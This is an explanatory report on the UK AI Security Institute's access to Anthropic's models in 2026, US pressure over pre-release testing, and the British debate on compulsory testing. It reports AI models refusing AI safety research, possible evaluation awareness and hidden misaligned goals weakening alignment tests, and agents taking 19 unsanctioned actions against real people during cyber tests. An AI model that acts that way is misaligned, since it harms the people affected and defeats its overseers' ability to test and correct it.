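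METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but disputes parts of the reasoning. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from them. It also criticised Anthropic's reliance on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them had at first said that this was likely or already possible but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

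METR also assessed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. It found the redactions reasonable overall, but thought Anthropic could have released some of the information from one of them with little downside.

METR was formally restricted by a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of its whole review. METR disclosed these terms in an appendix, along with the only change that came from Anthropic's publication review, a rewording to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. AISI may have had more freedom than METR, but readers cannot check this from the 2025 summaries. AISI had a different job from METR, which was judging an argument rather than testing a model, but AISI did not say in its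 summaries whether it agreed with Anthropic's wider conclusions about either model's safety.

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models, and that these refusals had been especially common in AISI's tests. In its review, METR at first objected that Anthropic had not explained the improvement. Anthropic then explained it to METR privately, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation.

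## Could the institute insist on access or stop a release?

AISI could not insist on access to Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, or stop their release. Anthropic made both release decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on which tests and protections a model needs before release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees that policy, decided the level of protection for Opus 4.5, partly on the basis of outside tests. For Sonnet 4.5, the policy required no further testing, because Anthropic judged that the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors. AISI's week with Sonnet 4.5 was therefore optional under Anthropic's rules as well as under British law. A bad result would still have given Anthropic a strong reason to delay a release.

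Anthropic still makes these decisions itself. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks and limit staff use of it, because without better safeguards people could misuse the model or it could take unauthorised actions such as hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. A company can therefore hold back a model without an order from a regulator, but Anthropic also sets the standard the model must meet and judges when it has done so.

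### Which Claude models AISI received in 2026

AISI continued to test Claude models through the first half of 2026, but its published results don't always show whether it had access to them before release.

| Model | AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Tested both by April; unclear whether before release |
| Mythos Preview | Tested by April, while Anthropic was withholding it from general release |
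| Opus 4.7 | Tested a snapshot, so probably before release |
| Mythos 5 | Tested in July, after launch; unclear whether also before |
| Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly no access before launch |
| Opus 5.5 | No confirmed access before launch |
| Mythos 5.2 | Tested a pre-release version |

The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because of its hacking ability. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat as Bank of England to convene chiefs* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had confirmed that AISI tested the model, which he called the most capable for cyber that AISI had evaluated. AISI also had access to Mythos 5 when, as Ticong notes, the model was otherwise restricted to selected US organisations.

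### The refusals of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 let vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies, according to the FT report as relayed by The Next Web in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some in Britain feared that only Washington would review the most advanced models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

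In its public response, the Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and said that AISI was still working closely with the company. It also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a week earlier.

ITPro described the episode as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Taken literally, this is wrong, because AISI did not test Claude Haiku 4.5 before its release in 2025. The Financial Times made a narrower claim, that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Haiku 4.5 doesn't contradict this, since Anthropic did not consider it a frontier model. But even this claim is hard to confirm, because the record for early 2026 has gaps.

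On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and its stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

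The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that AISI did not have access to it, and according to Anthropic's launch announcement, only a set of US organisations could use it. The account of the White House request relies on unnamed officials, but they come from both governments. An American official explained the request to Politico, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

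The evidence that Anthropic refused access to Opus 5.5 is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but relies on Politico's report of the request, and neither company had confirmed the request. Politico cited Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, as evidence that the company was complying. Opus 5.5 was already out when the report appeared, so AISI could presumably have used the ordinary version like any customer. But it would have missed the period when Anthropic could fix problems before launch, and it would not have had the unprotected variants that Anthropic supplied in 2025.

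### Why Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. US policy is the most likely reason. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". In June, the US had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had no access to Mythos 5.1, although it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September. This suggests a general limit on foreign bodies rather than a dispute with Britain.

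Two facts fit this explanation less well. AISI tested Mythos 5 despite the American limits on that model, and OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The US government may have finished its own review of Astra first, or it may have applied its policy unevenly. Politico's report also came more than three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 launch, and it is not publicly known when the White House first made its request.

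Another possible reason is the security incident in AISI's own cyber tests that summer. On 4 August, AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI's investigation of 23 October, by Järviniemi and colleagues, found similar failures in other companies' models, though the failures were most prominent in Mythos 5.

Ticong reports that Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations, acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and tightened its containment and monitoring. Anthropic could reasonably have hesitated to give AISI a stronger model before finishing those changes. But a pause in cyber tests would not explain why it withheld the model from AISI's other teams, or why ENISA did not have it. OpenAI, whose model took the other two actions, kept sharing new models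 with AISI. The incident may have made Anthropic more willing to go along with Washington, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### How access resumed

The US government reversed its position within three weeks of Politico's report. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the Trump administration. The Straits Times carried Reuters' story on the change, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which included no immediate comment from the White House or either company. The British government confirmed the change the next day. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Narayan's statement is the best on-the-record evidence that the US government had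 been an obstacle.

Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The reversal also permitted companies to share their models but did not require them to.

Anthropic shared at least one more model with AISI, which tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The company launched that model in November. The date of the test is unclear, but it most likely fell between the American reversal and the launch. If so, AISI missed early access to Mythos 5.1, and perhaps Opus 5.5, but regained it for Mythos 5.2. It is not known whether Anthropic ever gave AISI Mythos 5.1.

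### What the law required in December 2026

No British statute requires an AI company to let AISI test a model, and none allows AISI to stop a release. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

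The Labour government had planned to close the first of these gaps. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* describes a bill, expected soon after the 2024 election, that would have required companies to provide their models to AISI for testing. Ministers repeatedly delayed it because they feared a backlash from the new American administration. By December 2025, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had all but confirmed that there would be no general AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

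The Labour MP Alex Sobel made a narrower proposal in September 2026. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would make it illegal to build superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to monitor and limit systems that might lead to it. Monitoring might involve access to some models, but the bill's main purpose is the ban, not having AISI test each new release. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

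At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic and other leading developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments, which in Anthropic's case means the US government. They also promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies set themselves. They did not promise AISI any access.

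Other jurisdictions have gone further, though none of the main schemes gives AISI a right to test:

- **United States.** Testing rests on agreements. The ones with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary process in which companies would share models 30 days before wider release.
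- **European Union.** Companies that sign the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found.
- **California.** SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators but does not require them to involve any.

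The American system is more coercive than its voluntary terms suggest. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, written when OpenAI was staggering a release at the White House's request, says the process "doesn't seem all that voluntary". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites sources who say Washington later began to decide which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the White House still called participation voluntary. The June export restrictions show that this power comes from existing trade law, which the US government can use against companies based on its territory. Britain has no comparable power over Anthropic.

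### Should testing be compulsory?

The Mythos 5.1 episode strengthened the argument for a legal power. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called on governments to make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If that is right, a model that AISI doesn't test may be examined less thoroughly, which would matter to users outside Britain too. The Next Web quotes both men.

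The committee argues that government, because it is answerable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts and what safeguards those risks need. At present Anthropic decides both for its own models. The public seems to agree with the committee. In YouGov polling reported in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, 96% wanted audits of powerful AI systems and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe ones. Support might have been lower if the questions had included a drawback, such as losing access to new models.

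The government's main objection is that a British law passed alone could restrict the country's access to frontier AI. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, in which he rejected compulsory testing and said that companies in the US and China develop most frontier AI (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The headline of Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, summarises the position. The committee, which supports new powers, acknowledges that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

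Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute is more pessimistic about either course. McBride argues that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testers that relies on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. On this view, a statute would only make American suspicion worse. McBride also thinks voluntary access will not last, and called any British AI strategy that depends on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

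One clear advantage of cooperation over compulsion is the extra help testers can get. In 2025 Anthropic gave the government testers prototypes, internal documents and daily contact with its staff. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to get that kind of help from a company that resented the order. But companies also have their own reasons to prefer voluntary testing. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the closer ties that OpenAI and Anthropic were building with testing bodies as part of an effort to avoid strict rules.

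The events of September 2026 weaken the arguments both for and against a law. Reynolds fears that Britain would lose access to new models if it passed one, but AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though no such law existed. Yet a law might not have helped. Anthropic had not made Mythos 5.1 available in Britain, so a rule requiring testing before a model went on sale there would not have applied. A broader rule would have required Anthropic to defy a request from the US government.

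A British law would have more force over models for general use, such as Opus 5.5, because a company that refused a test could lose its British customers. The disagreement then depends on whether a company would give up the British market to avoid a test and whether ministers would take that risk, neither of which is known. Anthropic already shares models with AISI by choice, which suggests that testing is not a heavy burden. Pressure from Washington could still affect these decisions.

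Even if Britain had the power to stop a release, it could only keep a dangerous model off its own market, and attackers abroad could still use the model against British targets. That is a good reason to seek international rules. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records Andy Burnham, the prime minister, calling on 30 November for nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always control AI. Amodei has suggested a different route, in which the US Congress would empower a federal centre to decide when developers must pause training. Such a body would have authority over Anthropic that AISI lacks. The parliamentary committee wants both domestic powers and international rules, and is collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.
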